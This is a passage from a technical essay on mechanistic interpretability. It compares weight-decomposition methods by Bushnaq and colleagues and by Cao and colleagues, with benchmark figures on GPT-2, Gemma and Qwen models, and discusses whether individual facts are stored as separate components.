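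The decomposition is approximate. Using just the components that the decomposition identifies as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A brief adversarial search changes the predictions moderately, and a long one ruins them. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more resistance to such attacks but don't think it should be complete, because an adversary can always combine small amounts of noise from unused components. The same is true of a heavily loaded Hebbian matrix, where every item has its own outer product, so failing this test doesn't show that the components are wrong.

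Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition is right. They tie each component to a feature of the network's activity, and train the components to reproduce the output of the matrix under study, not that of the whole model. To test whether a component has a coherent meaning, they showed a language model four examples that activate the component and one that doesn't, and asked for the odd one out, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

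| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues made this comparison themselves, using one matrix per model. They left out the requirements that the components add up to the weights and that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects on their results. Those requirements are the ones that rule out an invented look-up table. Removing a few components from Qwen-3-8B affected the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones. This is stronger evidence that the components are useful for editing than that the weights consist of them.

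*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is applied to larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, and looks for units with few connections. One variant uses only the weights. The preference for few connections plays the same role as the rule that all entries in the small grid are +1 or −1. Both are assumptions that don't come from the matrix itself.

### Would a fact show up?

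Most of the components found so far handle general patterns. When Cao and colleagues decomposed all of GPT-2 small, they found a component for words that follow a name, but none specifically for words that follow "John". Another component responds to NBC, ABC and Fox alike.

The numbers also make it unlikely that each fact has its own component in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. At 2 bits per weight, the roughly 28 million weights in the matrices they decomposed could hold about 3.7 million facts of 15 bits each. The model may have learned far fewer, but even 1% of that would be 37,000 facts, nearly four times the number of components in use.

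Part of this shortage may come from how components are counted. A component counts as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. A component that was essential for a rare fact, but needed only once in ten million words, would fall below that threshold and count as unused. A fact could also correspond to a combination of components, such as one for France and one for capitals, neither of which is specific to that fact.

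A more decisive experiment would use invented facts, so that the researchers know exactly what the model has learned. They could train two copies from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, but leave one fact out of the second copy's data. They would then give the decomposition method only the finished weights and some ordinary text. If the facts are stored separately, the method should find a component in the first copy that the model needs for questions about the extra fact, however they are worded, but not for unrelated questions. Removing that component should erase that fact and no others, even when other components not needed for the question being asked are also removed.

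If removing components always erased either no facts or a large group of them, the weights would look more like the five symbols of the error-correcting code. Finding no components would be harder to interpret, because these methods look for outer products that add up to the weights and could miss a discrete code that combines its parts in some other way.
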